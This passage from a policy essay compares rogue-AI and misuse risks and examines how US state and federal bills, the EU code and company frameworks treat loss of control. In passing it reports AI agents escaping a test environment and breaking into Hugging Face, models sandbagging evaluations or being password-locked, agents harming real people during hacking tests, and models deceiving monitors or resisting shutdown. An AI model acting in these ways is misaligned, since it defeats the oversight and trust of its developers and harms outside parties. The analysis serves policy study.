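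The conflict is sharpest over corrigibility, a system's acceptance of correction from people. Corrigibility is one of the most direct protections against rogue AI because it lets developers repair a bad goal. It would also let anyone who had taken control of the developer, such as a dictator, replace a good goal with a bad one. An AGI that resisted misuse might refuse the dictator's changes, but it might also refuse its developers' attempts to correct their own mistakes.

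Robustness research, which tries to keep a model's behaviour stable on unfamiliar or hostile inputs, has fewer side effects. Success would make jailbreaks harder without giving anyone finer control over the model's goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung caution that a perfectly robust system would be hard to redirect if its developers had chosen its goals badly.

They conclude that some influential techniques probably do raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, but call the matter "necessarily speculative". They reason from how each technique works and who could use it, without measuring how much any technique adds to the risk, and they examine only a few techniques in a fast-moving field. The conclusion seems sound for developers, who can retrain their own models. For ordinary users, it depends on how well refusals hold up in future systems, which nobody can yet know.

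### When alignment is still worth the risk

Someone who works on alignment can accept all of this and continue, provided the work prevents more harm than it enables. As an invented example, let A be the chance that AGI turns out aligned, T the chance of a catastrophic takeover if it is misaligned, and M the chance of catastrophic misuse if it is aligned. The total risk is (1 − A) × T + A × M. Suppose that T is 50%, M is 10%, and research raises A from 50% to 80%. The risk from misuse then rises from 5% to 8%, but the total risk falls from 30% to 18%.

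| | A = 50% | A = 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of takeover | 25% | 10% |
| Risk of misuse | 5% | 8% |
| Total | 30% | 18% |

The research makes misuse more likely but still cuts the total risk by two fifths. In this model, better alignment lowers the total whenever T is greater than M. Someone who shares MIRI's view that loss of control is the default outcome would put T very high and support the work. Someone convinced that the first aligned AGI would belong to a tyrant might put M higher than T, and would then expect each advance in alignment to raise the total risk.

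The example treats the two catastrophes as equally bad and assumes that research changes only A. The second assumption may be too generous to the research. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung mention that techniques which work fairly well, but not reliably, could give developers a false sense of safety and make them careless.

Alignment researchers can also choose methods with a smaller trade-off. Besides robustness, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung favour AI control, which aims to prevent a system from doing harm even if it is misaligned. They propose research on "worst-case AI safety" to find ways to prevent a takeover without giving operators fine control over a system's behaviour. They also want alignment researchers to assess in their technical papers how malicious people might use the results, and safety evaluators to consider misuse by a model's designers as well as its users.

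Defenders of alignment can also reply that a society that succeeds at alignment can still restrict who uses aligned AI. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that social measures, such as slowing a race between developers, rarely reduce one risk at the expense of the other. They expect these measures to affect misuse more than a sudden takeover. Misuse depends on people's motives, their access to AI and how closely others watch them, whereas society could do little about a sufficiently powerful hostile system once it had escaped control.

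### Four government strategies

Choosing a national strategy can involve the same kind of trade-off. Barnett and Scher rate four strategies on the four dangers they consider most serious. The ratings are their own judgements, based mainly on a general description of each strategy, and reflect the views of MIRI's technical governance team rather than MIRI as a whole.

| Strategy | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
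|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries jointly build the means to stop dangerous AI work, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | The US government takes charge of AI development and races to build superintelligence | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Private companies carry on with little government intervention | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Rival countries slow one another down by threatening to sabotage AI projects | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

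Barnett and Scher rate the National Project low on misuse risk and high on loss-of-control risk. They expect the government to guard the models closely, so fewer terrorists and hostile states would get them. But they also expect it to use its lead to build superintelligence quickly, with little time to be careful or notice problems. They worry that this rush could end in disaster even if alignment is easy.

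If a government switched from the Light-Touch strategy to a National Project, then by these ratings the danger from misuse would fall from high to low, but the danger of losing control to rogue AI would stay high. The dangers of war and lock-in would both rise from medium to high.

The low rating for misuse also depends on a narrow definition, because Barnett and Scher count an authoritarian seizure of power as lock-in rather than misuse. If misuse includes rulers who use AI to entrench themselves, the National Project would reduce misuse by terrorists but give the government more opportunity for it. Even the protection against terrorists isn't assured, since Barnett and Scher list the spread of dangerous abilities among seven ways the project could fail.

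Threat of Sabotage contains a different conflict, because security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep models from terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to monitor the projects and interfere. If a developer made its systems impenetrable, thieves could not take its models, but rival governments could no longer stop a project that was about to produce an uncontrollable AI.

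Barnett and Scher give even their preferred strategy a middling rating for lock-in. A long halt would require close, centralised control of the world's computing power, which they say carries a major risk of authoritarianism.

The National Project's high rating for loss of control is open to challenge. With one project instead of several competing companies, the government could impose safeguards everywhere at once, which Barnett and Scher list as an advantage. They also say that a halt might be easier to arrange with fewer developers, and that the project could change course if it decided its strategy was too dangerous. The rating therefore depends on the assumption that a government that set out to win a race would keep racing.

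### Open weights and concentrated power

The dispute over open-weight models is about who should be able to use powerful AI. Restricting their release keeps capable models from criminals, but it leaves them under the control of a few companies and governments. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see strong considerations on both sides. Open release gives more people the chance to misuse a model and makes it harder to ensure that everyone runs an aligned version. But for now it also helps independent researchers with small budgets study safety, and it prevents the concentration of power that would make a catastrophic seizure of control easier.

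A restriction on open weights could therefore lower or raise the risk of rogue AI. It would prevent people from removing a model's safety training or giving an uncontrolled copy its own servers, but fewer outsiders would be able to discover that a model was misaligned. Developers could make up for some of that loss by giving independent researchers supervised access to closed models, though this would not reduce the developers' own power.

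Martin describes a similar problem with surveillance. If small groups can use AI to make devastating weapons, a government may need to watch for them. He worries about "mission creep", in which the surveillance spreads beyond its original purpose. In one of his scenarios, a temporary surveillance state, meant to prevent misuse or an AI takeover, becomes permanent. He concludes that some misuse risks call for "seemingly contradictory approaches", and that no single strategy is enough.

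More capable models will make the dispute over open weights harder to settle, because they would be more dangerous in a terrorist's hands and would also give more power to the government that controls them. People who agree about the risk of terrorism may still disagree about open weights because they trust governments and AI companies to different degrees.

### Security and the race between countries

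Governments often treat the spread of AI as a national security issue, and many of the resulting measures help against both rogue AI and misuse. Barnett and Scher say that export controls on chips and better protection of model weights would help with both a National Project and an international halt. They disagree with supporters of the National Project about what the United States should do with the lead that such measures protect.

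Barnett and Scher fear that an openly declared national project would look to other countries like an attempt to build a decisive weapon. China might join the race or try to sabotage the American effort. They compare this with the Manhattan Project, which the United States began partly because it feared that Nazi Germany would get an atomic bomb first. Each side could then move faster in response to the other's efforts to protect itself, leaving both with less time for alignment.

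Barnett and Scher suggest that researchers investigate whether export controls antagonise China, encourage it to build its own chip industry, or push its developers to find more efficient methods. If so, the controls would slow the spread of dangerous models at first but make a later agreement to stop developing them harder to reach or enforce.

A supporter of the National Project could answer that China will build powerful AI whatever the United States does, and that a country with a long lead can slow down near the end without being overtaken. That is possible, but leaders would have to give up some of their lead when it seems most valuable, and they would have to know how large it was. Barnett and Scher expect the lead to be difficult to measure, because the other side's models may be secret or may appear weaker in tests than they are.

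### What rules about release miss

Many AI rules take effect when a company puts a product on the market. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) traces this to ordinary product regulation, which assumes that development ends before use begins and that the danger comes from use outside the company. Both assumptions hold when a customer misuses a model, but not in the case of the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was still testing its models.

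A developer may restrict a system less inside the company than it would for any customer. Internally, companies often use "helpful-only" models, which they train to comply with any request. Internal systems may be able to change experimental code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. They may also change continually, so an assessment may be out of date within a few months. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds that developers will use the most advanced systems internally before anyone else can use them.

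Outsiders learn about problems in a public model from users, journalists, independent researchers and competitors. For an internal model, regulators depend largely on what the company chooses to tell them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where companies submit their plans before they test a drug on people.

The gap is clearest in a proposed American federal law that Kwon and Casper examined. It would have evaluators look for scheming and loss of control, but regulators could enforce it only against systems a company had released. California's and New York's frontier AI laws address internal use, but they don't define how extensive that use must be before some of the duties apply.

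European law may reach further. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies that the EU's AI Act may cover models they never release. Kwon and Casper also read several of the Act's provisions as covering such models, with only a narrow exemption for scientific research. So the law does not ignore internal deployment everywhere. The more common problem is that a regulator may not know a system exists, or may hear about a change to it too late.

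This matters more if companies stop releasing their best models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to describe a debate over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Such a policy would strongly protect against misuse by customers. It would also reduce the number of places where a misaligned system could act, but leave the dangers inside the company. A spokesperson for Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

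Limiting the most powerful AI to internal use would also give a few companies sole access to it, which raises the same worry about concentrated power as a ban on open weights. Mills reports that one solution under discussion is for companies to sell products built on these models without giving customers the models themselves. That would spread some of the benefits, but the companies would still decide who received them.

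Rules could instead start earlier. In October 2026, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* warned that risks were emerging during development and that progress had outpaced several of the practices for managing them. AISI wants to help the industry develop better practices but does not intend to impose requirements, so its work alone won't close the legal gap.

### When tests and monitoring fail

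A low score on a test for misuse means little unless the model performed as well as it could. In laboratory experiments, models have already scored low on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, says that AISI had no evidence at that time of models doing this unless testers prompted them to. That was reassuring about 2025 models, but it does not justify relying on later models' test scores.

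People can also make a model hide its abilities. Barnett and Scher point out that a developer could "password-lock" a model so that it is less helpful to anyone without the password. A government inspector would then underestimate what the owner could do with the model. The deception would conceal possible misuse, and a search for signs that the model had its own goals might not detect it.

Some tests for misuse can increase the danger from rogue AI. In AISI's July 2026 hacking tests, for example, agents used their internet access to act against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests while it improved security, and had resumed most of its evaluations by the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Confining a test more tightly gives a misaligned agent less room to act, but it also makes the test less realistic,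 so testers may underestimate what the model could do for a criminal.

If tests before use are unreliable, developers still have monitors, which read a system's actions and reasoning during use. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that in AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models, many of the properties that make such monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. People would therefore be less likely to catch a model misbehaving, though this does not mean that models misbehave more often.

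Weaker monitoring reduces protection against rogue AI more than protection against misuse. When a customer asks for help with a weapon, the company can examine the request, check who sent it and close the account, even if the model's reasoning is hard to follow. When a system does something nobody asked for, there is no suspicious request to examine, so the developer has to recognise the danger from the system's behaviour. If the system is used only inside the company, there may be no one outside who could notice the danger first.

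## How do proposals, laws and company rules word the two?

Most recent rules and proposals on AI safety mention both weapons and loss of control. They differ on how much harm counts as a catastrophe, what a developer has to report and who can stop a dangerous model. These details matter more than the list of dangers, because a law can mention rogue AI and still require nothing until somebody is hurt.

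California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules, but the United States has no compulsory national system. Scribner (2026), in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*, describes a voluntary one that can give the federal government up to 30 days' early access to new models. People inside and outside Congress have proposed stronger measures:

- Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists it as H.R. 9925, pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee.
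- Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, announced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), another U.S. House of Representatives bill, two days later.
- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that lawmakers presented the legislation on 23 September.
- Anthropic has shown congressional offices a draft bill of its own, which Politico obtained and reported on 16 October.
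- The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act* is a proposal that the non-profit published on 4 December. The institute observes that no federal law yet requires developers to evaluate risks before release.

The table compares these with the rules already adopted.

| Text and status | What counts as catastrophe | Is rogue behaviour named? | What triggers a duty | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
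| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Yes | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a safety framework, follow it, report incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Much the same as California | Yes | Much the same as California | Much the same, but with 72 hours to report incidents |
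| EU Code of Practice, published in July 2025, voluntary | No fixed number | Yes, as one of four named risks | Offering a model with "systemic risk" under the AI Act | Assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents |
| FRONTIER Act, House bill | Same numbers as California | Yes | Same computing threshold, with more duties for bigger companies | Framework, audits, incident reports; obey emergency orders |
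| Anthropic's draft, under revision | Same numbers as California | Yes | Imminent danger, before the government can block a model | Outside evaluation; obey a court's order |
| AI Kill Switch Act, House bill | 10 deaths or $100 million, but some incidents need no harm | Yes, and it is the main subject | An incident, such as a model resisting shutdown | Keep the ability to shut models down; obey orders |
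| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed in Congress | Humanity losing power, with no number | Yes | Building a system with prohibited abilities | Do not build it |
| AI Threat Prevention Act, proposal | Names cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons | Yes, as evading human control | Using or deploying a dangerous system | Independent testing first; a ban on the most dangerous systems |

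### Fifty people or a billion dollars

SB 53 supplies the definition that most of the American texts copy. Under it, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also happen in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
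- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Help with weapons is misuse, and evading control is rogue behaviour. The clause about crimes without oversight can cover either, because it applies to unsupervised crimes whoever had the idea for them. It therefore suits the cases Ngo had in mind, in which someone sends an agent to act by itself.

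The definition fits human hackers less well. A criminal who directs each step of a model's attack is supervising the model, and SB 53's weapons clause does not mention cyberweapons. The FRONTIER Act adds cyberweapons and replaces "expert-level" help with help that is not publicly available, so a developer could not defend a model by arguing that its advice was below expert level.

None of these definitions would cover a seizure of power that killed few people, although 80,000 Hours ranks extreme power concentration second among the world's problems. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act also exclude lawful activity by the federal government, so their definitions would not cover a president's use of AI to entrench himself if the law allowed it.

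Human extinction and 51 serious injuries belong to the same category. But for the largest developers, the FRONTIER Act does take the size of the harm into account. They would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether their safety measures are adequate. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is.

The result of that test depends heavily on whether the judge considers extinction. Suppose a model is expected to bring $100 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of enabling a cyberattack that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the judge also counts extinction and values each of 8 billion lives at $10 million, extinction would cost $80 quadrillion, and a chance of about one in 800,000 would cancel the whole benefit. A judge who shares MIRI's view would therefore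 fail a model that would pass with a judge who left extinction out because nobody can measure the risk.

### Which models are covered

Both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act apply to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, called this threshold an acceptable starting point but warned that it might miss some powerful models. That becomes more likely as training gets more efficient, because a later model could be just as capable and still fall below the threshold.

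The FRONTIER Act would make this hard to correct. Officials would have to review the threshold every two years and account for efficiency gains, but they could only raise it, not lower it. If smaller models became dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them. As with chip tracking, this restriction would probably weaken protection against misuse more than protection against rogue AI.

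Anthropic (2026) proposed a lower figure in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June. The framework would cover developers of models that need more than 10²⁵ operations, if the company also earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. It suggests that governments might later use a threshold based on what models can do. But the revenue and spending tests would exempt a small company with a dangerous model, even though the danger from a misaligned system doesn't depend on its developer's finances.

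### What a developer has to report

A government would learn from incident reports that a model had gone rogue inside a company, so the wording of the reporting rules matters. Under SB 53, whose text CounselStack reproduces, loss of control of a model or theft of its weights is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act drops this condition for both.

The AI Kill Switch Act has a different list. A company would have to report within 15 days if its model interfered with a shutdown, hid its abilities or actions from a monitor, or caused 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through conduct that its developer or operator did not intend. It would also have to report any other "loss-of-control scenario". The next table applies the three texts to four invented cases in which nobody is hurt.

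| Case | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent escapes its test environment and breaks into another company | Probably not reportable | Reportable as loss of control | Unclear, because the bill exempts structured testing |
| A thief copies a model's weights | Not reportable | Reportable | Not reportable |
| A model deceives its developer to get around monitoring | Reportable if it makes catastrophe materially more likely | Reportable on the same condition | Reportable |
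| A terrorist gets a model's help with a weapon, and police stop the plot | Not reportable as an incident | Not reportable as an incident | Probably not reportable |

Both federal bills would require reports of rogue behaviour that causes no harm, but none of the three texts clearly requires a report when a model has helped a terrorist and luck or the police prevented the attack. Yet regulators could learn as much from that failure of safeguards as from a model's escape. The FRONTIER Act partly fills this gap, because it would also require large developers to report catastrophic risks that arise from their models.

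The first case is modelled on the break-in at Hugging Face. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, presents the AI Kill Switch Act as a response to that break-in. But the bill counts incidents only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. A regulator could argue that the testing ended when the agents reached another company's servers, but a developer's lawyers could still argue that the exemption applies. The bill's printed text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own, which probably explains why the exemption fits the case poorly.

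*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, reads that bill as covering any model that breaks out of its testing sandbox. That seems the natural reading, though the bill doesn't define "loss of control", and neither does SB 53. Other texts define it in very different ways:

- In the AI Kill Switch Act, it is a model pursuing, outside structured testing, a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.
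- In the EU Code of Practice, it is people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- In the International AI Safety Report, it is AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

OpenAI's agents pursued a goal of that kind, but whether they meet the Kill Switch definition depends on whether they were still in structured testing when they broke into Hugging Face. They arguably meet the EU's definition for the days before OpenAI noticed them, but not the International AI Safety Report's, because people regained control. Outside testing, the Kill Switch definition is broad enough to cover trivial faults. A deployed model that flattered customers to earn better ratings would be pursuing a goal nobody intended, and a company that reported every such case would overwhelm the government with reports. A definition that requires control to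 be lost permanently is too narrow, because a report would be useless by then.

### Who may stop a model

In June the US Commerce Department stopped two of Anthropic's models because of a jailbreak, using export controls rather than a law designed for the purpose. Lieu argues that the government had to improvise with a blunt trade measure, with no risk thresholds and no option between doing nothing and a complete shutdown.

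His bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order measures such as suspending some accounts, cutting off all users or shutting the system down. The company would have to obey at once. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. Ignoring it could bring fines of up to $20 million a day.

But Lieu's example doesn't fit this power well. The Secretary could act only after an incident had occurred, but in June the government feared what someone might do with a jailbroken model. Whether a jailbreak alone would count as an incident depends on whether a model that obeys a criminal is pursuing a goal its developer "did not intend". The bill clearly covers a model that resists shutdown, but until people die or the damage reaches $100 million, it only arguably covers a model that criminals have learned to misuse.

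The FRONTIER Act allows earlier action. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order. Because the power covers development and internal use, officials could use it against a rogue system that no customer had used.

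It would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect companies from improvised orders like the one in June, but the government would have to show that the risk was imminent. Police can often tell that a terrorist attack is close from purchases, messages or an informant. A misaligned system that hides its aims may give no such warning, so the government might be unable to show imminence until it was too late to act.

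### Anthropic's draft and its critics

Anthropic's draft bill sets a higher bar. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays Politico's account that the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk on the scale of SB 53's threshold. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. That list does not include chemical or nuclear weapons.

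Novara Media's headline *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) is slightly misleading. The 50-life threshold limits when the government can force a shutdown, so a company could still switch off its own model at any time. The threshold also applies equally to misuse and rogue AI.

The procedure drew more serious criticism than the number. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to issue a blocking order, and the court would not defer to the department or to outside evaluators. The court would have to consider how the order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft wouldn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

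The evaluators might not help the court much. They could certify themselves, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* reports that the companies they evaluate could pay them. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, evaluators would need a licence and would lose it if they failed to follow their plan or stay independent.

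Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and answers in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, so courts should apply a meaningful standard, as they do for urgent chemical or workplace dangers. He added that the threshold came from California law and that the government would keep its other powers, such as export controls.

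Mowshowitz replies that chemical and workplace dangers are ordinary ones, where officials can weigh harms against benefits, while a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He wants the government to take a model down first and argue about it later. He points out that even the workplace law Cimino has in mind lets officials get a temporary court order without warning the company.

Anthropic has good reason to fear abuse, because it lost access to its own market for two weeks in June. But the FRONTIER Act already addresses much of that concern with short orders, quick hearings and a burden of proof on the government, without requiring officials to win a court case while a dangerous model is running. Anthropic's draft improves on the Act in other areas. Hashim credits it with good rules on company security and ways to handle containment failures and automated AI research, both of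 which matter for rogue AI.

For Anthropic, the most awkward differences are between the draft and the company's own framework. In June, Anthropic recommended that evaluators have no financial interest in the developer, and suggested licensing them, rating them and assigning the best ones at random. It offered court enforcement as only one of several options. A company spokesperson nevertheless said the draft represented the framework's proposals.

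Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, describes Anthropic as on the defensive despite its reputation for promoting safety. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic will revise the bill. Cimino promised clearer wording on what states may still do and conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds".

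### What federal law would take from the states

Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act would both preempt state law, so federal rules would override state rules on the same subject. Trahan's office says its preemption clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could no longer impose new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk, but they could still regulate the people and businesses that use AI.

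This division affects the two dangers unequally. A state could still punish someone who used a model to attack a hospital, but it could not add its own reporting rules for a rogue system inside a laboratory. Replacing state laws does little harm if the federal law is stronger. The FRONTIER Act is stronger than SB 53 on incident reports. Anthropic's draft goes further than the FRONTIER Act. It would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, which Calvin thinks would probably leave courts with less power than they have now.

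The FRONTIER Act grew out of a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages, which critics attacked for overriding state laws, according to the policy newsletter Policy Gradients. In its statement *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) welcomes the revision but still objects to preemption. ARI also objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. That omission would matter most for rogue AI, since employees may be the only people who know what an unreleased model has done.

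### Would a ban on superintelligence reduce misuse?

A ban on superintelligence would prevent its misuse, such as a dictator using it to subjugate a country. But it would not stop a terrorist from downloading and misusing a model that already exists.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the American proposal from Sanders and Casar, would cover two kinds of system. The first matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The second could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which under the bill includes overthrowing or undermining the US government.

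Most people would not call a system that merely matches humans "superintelligent", and the best current models arguably match people at a broad range of intellectual tasks. Read literally, the ban might already apply to products on sale. That would make it much stronger against misuse than its title suggests, and much harder to pass. The other definition is based on what a system could do, regardless of who gave the orders, so it would cover both a machine that plotters might use for a coup and one that might attempt a coup by itself.

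The rest of the proposal is more relevant to misuse than the ban is. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* also announces a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. The agency would monitor frontier models for dangerous abilities and supervise their removal. The announcement is mostly about machines escaping control, but it mentions that people have used AI to create new viruses and warns of biological weapons. If the agency treated help with such weapons as a dangerous ability, it could make models less useful to terrorists.

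Even so, neither the pause nor the agency could recall an open-weight model from everyone who has a copy. A ban passed in September would not have stopped the cyberattacks of autumn 2026, which relied partly on such models.

Anyone who tried to get around Bernie Sanders' proposed ban on superintelligent AI could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face a "corporate death penalty". According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), it is unclear how much support the bill would attract. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports that a bill in Britain has the same aim, and links both bills to fears that powerful systems will escape human control.

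### Proposals from outside government

The Future of Life Institute has stressed different dangers in different proposals. Its submission to the Trump administration, *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (Van Beek, 2025), called for a moratorium on systems that might escape human control, including those that can improve or copy themselves, and for an off-switch in every advanced system. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), from July, uses help with a biological weapon as its main example. December's AI Threat Prevention Act covers both misuse and evasion of control. It would require testing before anyone uses a system as well as before release, so it should also cover internal models.

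The July proposal (Future of Life Institute, 2026) is a model law on strict liability, under which a developer would have to pay for catastrophic harm even if it had been careful. It compares frontier AI to activities the law treats as abnormally dangerous. Courts would not need to settle whether a model went rogue or followed a criminal's instructions, or whether anyone had been negligent, so the proposal avoids the problem that lawyers found after the Hugging Face break-in. It also defines a frontier model partly by its abilities, which would keep the law from becoming outdated as training gets cheaper.

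Liability works best for disasters of moderate size. The institute itself points out that the damage from one failure could exceed what victims or insurers can absorb. A company that caused a pandemic would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage, and if humanity went extinct, no one could sue.

MIRI would rather prevent the most dangerous systems altogether. Its draft international agreement of 2025 would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the level at which SB 53's requirements begin. Governments would monitor smaller runs and any sizeable group of AI chips. The agreement is meant to prevent superintelligence, but its rules would also make it very hard for a terrorist group to train a powerful model. Attackers could still misuse existing models, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one.

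*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, gives each danger a separate remedy. It proposes keeping track of AI chips and securing model weights to keep AI from terrorists, much as governments guard nuclear material. It relies on rivals' threats of sabotage to prevent any country from racing to a superintelligence, which that country might lose control of or use to dominate others. This approach is much like the Threat of Sabotage strategy that Barnett and Scher assess.

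Some bills in Congress address only one of the two dangers. Rep. Sherman's *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* would fund research into detecting and preventing self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation and self-replication in AI systems. It does not cover human misuse, such as a terrorist using an obedient model. Its emphasis on self-awareness may also misdirect the research, since a system can resist shutdown to pursue an ordinary goal without being aware of anything.

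A 2025 Senate bill took the opposite approach, with a single definition of risk that covers loss of control, scheming, weapons in the hands of foreign adversaries, threats to infrastructure, and harm to civil liberties and competition, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Unlike SB 53's definition, this one could include a bloodless seizure of power. But one test would have to detect problems that have little in common, and officials would need quite different powers to deal with a threat to competition than to deal with a scheming model.

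### Europe's code and the companies' own rules

The EU Code of Practice treats the two dangers more equally than most American texts do. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They must also report a serious security breach within five days, even if nobody has been hurt, and this applies whether a thief took the model's weights or the model copied them out itself. The International AI Safety Report, by contrast, imposes no duties and recommends no particular policies.

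The leading companies' own frameworks set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework set warning levels for misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and separate ones for a model able to reason its way around human control. OpenAI's April 2025 framework treated misuse and loss of control less equally. It set firm thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, but listed a model's ability to copy itself or undermine safeguards only as subjects for research. Scribner reports that OpenAI rewrote its rules after the Hugging Face break-in and added stronger monitoring and security.

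OpenAI's 2025 framework also set a much higher threshold for severe harm than any of the American laws or bills. It defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A disaster that killed 500 people would have counted as catastrophic in California but fallen below OpenAI's threshold.

OpenAI has also proposed a federal law, in a blueprint from June. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique written at the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objects that the blueprint leaves "severe risk" undefined and that there are no agreed tests for either loss of control or the ability to help with weapons. The lack of agreed tests is also a problem for most of the bills, because they require outside evaluation of abilities that nobody yet knows how to measure in a standard way.

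Companies can also change their promises. In 2023 Anthropic pledged to pause developing new models or delay their release if the models outpaced its safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced that pledge with a narrower one that depends partly on whether it is leading the race. Sanders's office accuses Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta of taking no meaningful steps to honour such commitments. That is too harsh on Anthropic and OpenAI, since Scribner reports that both said they had slowed development over safety concerns, though they resumed it after adding safeguards.

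SB 53 makes these promises partly enforceable, because a large developer must follow the framework it publishes. The developer may still rewrite the framework if it publishes its reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore loosen its rules about rogue AI while keeping firm rules about terrorists, without breaking the law. The FRONTIER Act would limit that freedom by letting the government set minimum requirements for every framework.

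## Do these organisations tell the public and lawmakers the same thing?

Most of the 2026 bills cover both rogue AI and misuse, but the organisations that want such laws often stress different dangers to voters and officials. In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute launched television advertisements about jobs and children, and in July it offered lawmakers a model law whose main example is a biological weapon. The Center for AI Safety is best known for a one-sentence public statement about extinction, while its director, Dan Hendrycks, advises governments largely about terrorists and rival states. MIRI warns both audiences about extinction but asks officials for less than it asks of the public.

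A fair comparison needs texts from about the same time. A 2023 statement and a 2026 bill may differ because of the Hugging Face break-in rather than because they were written for different audiences.

### MIRI: the same warning, a smaller request

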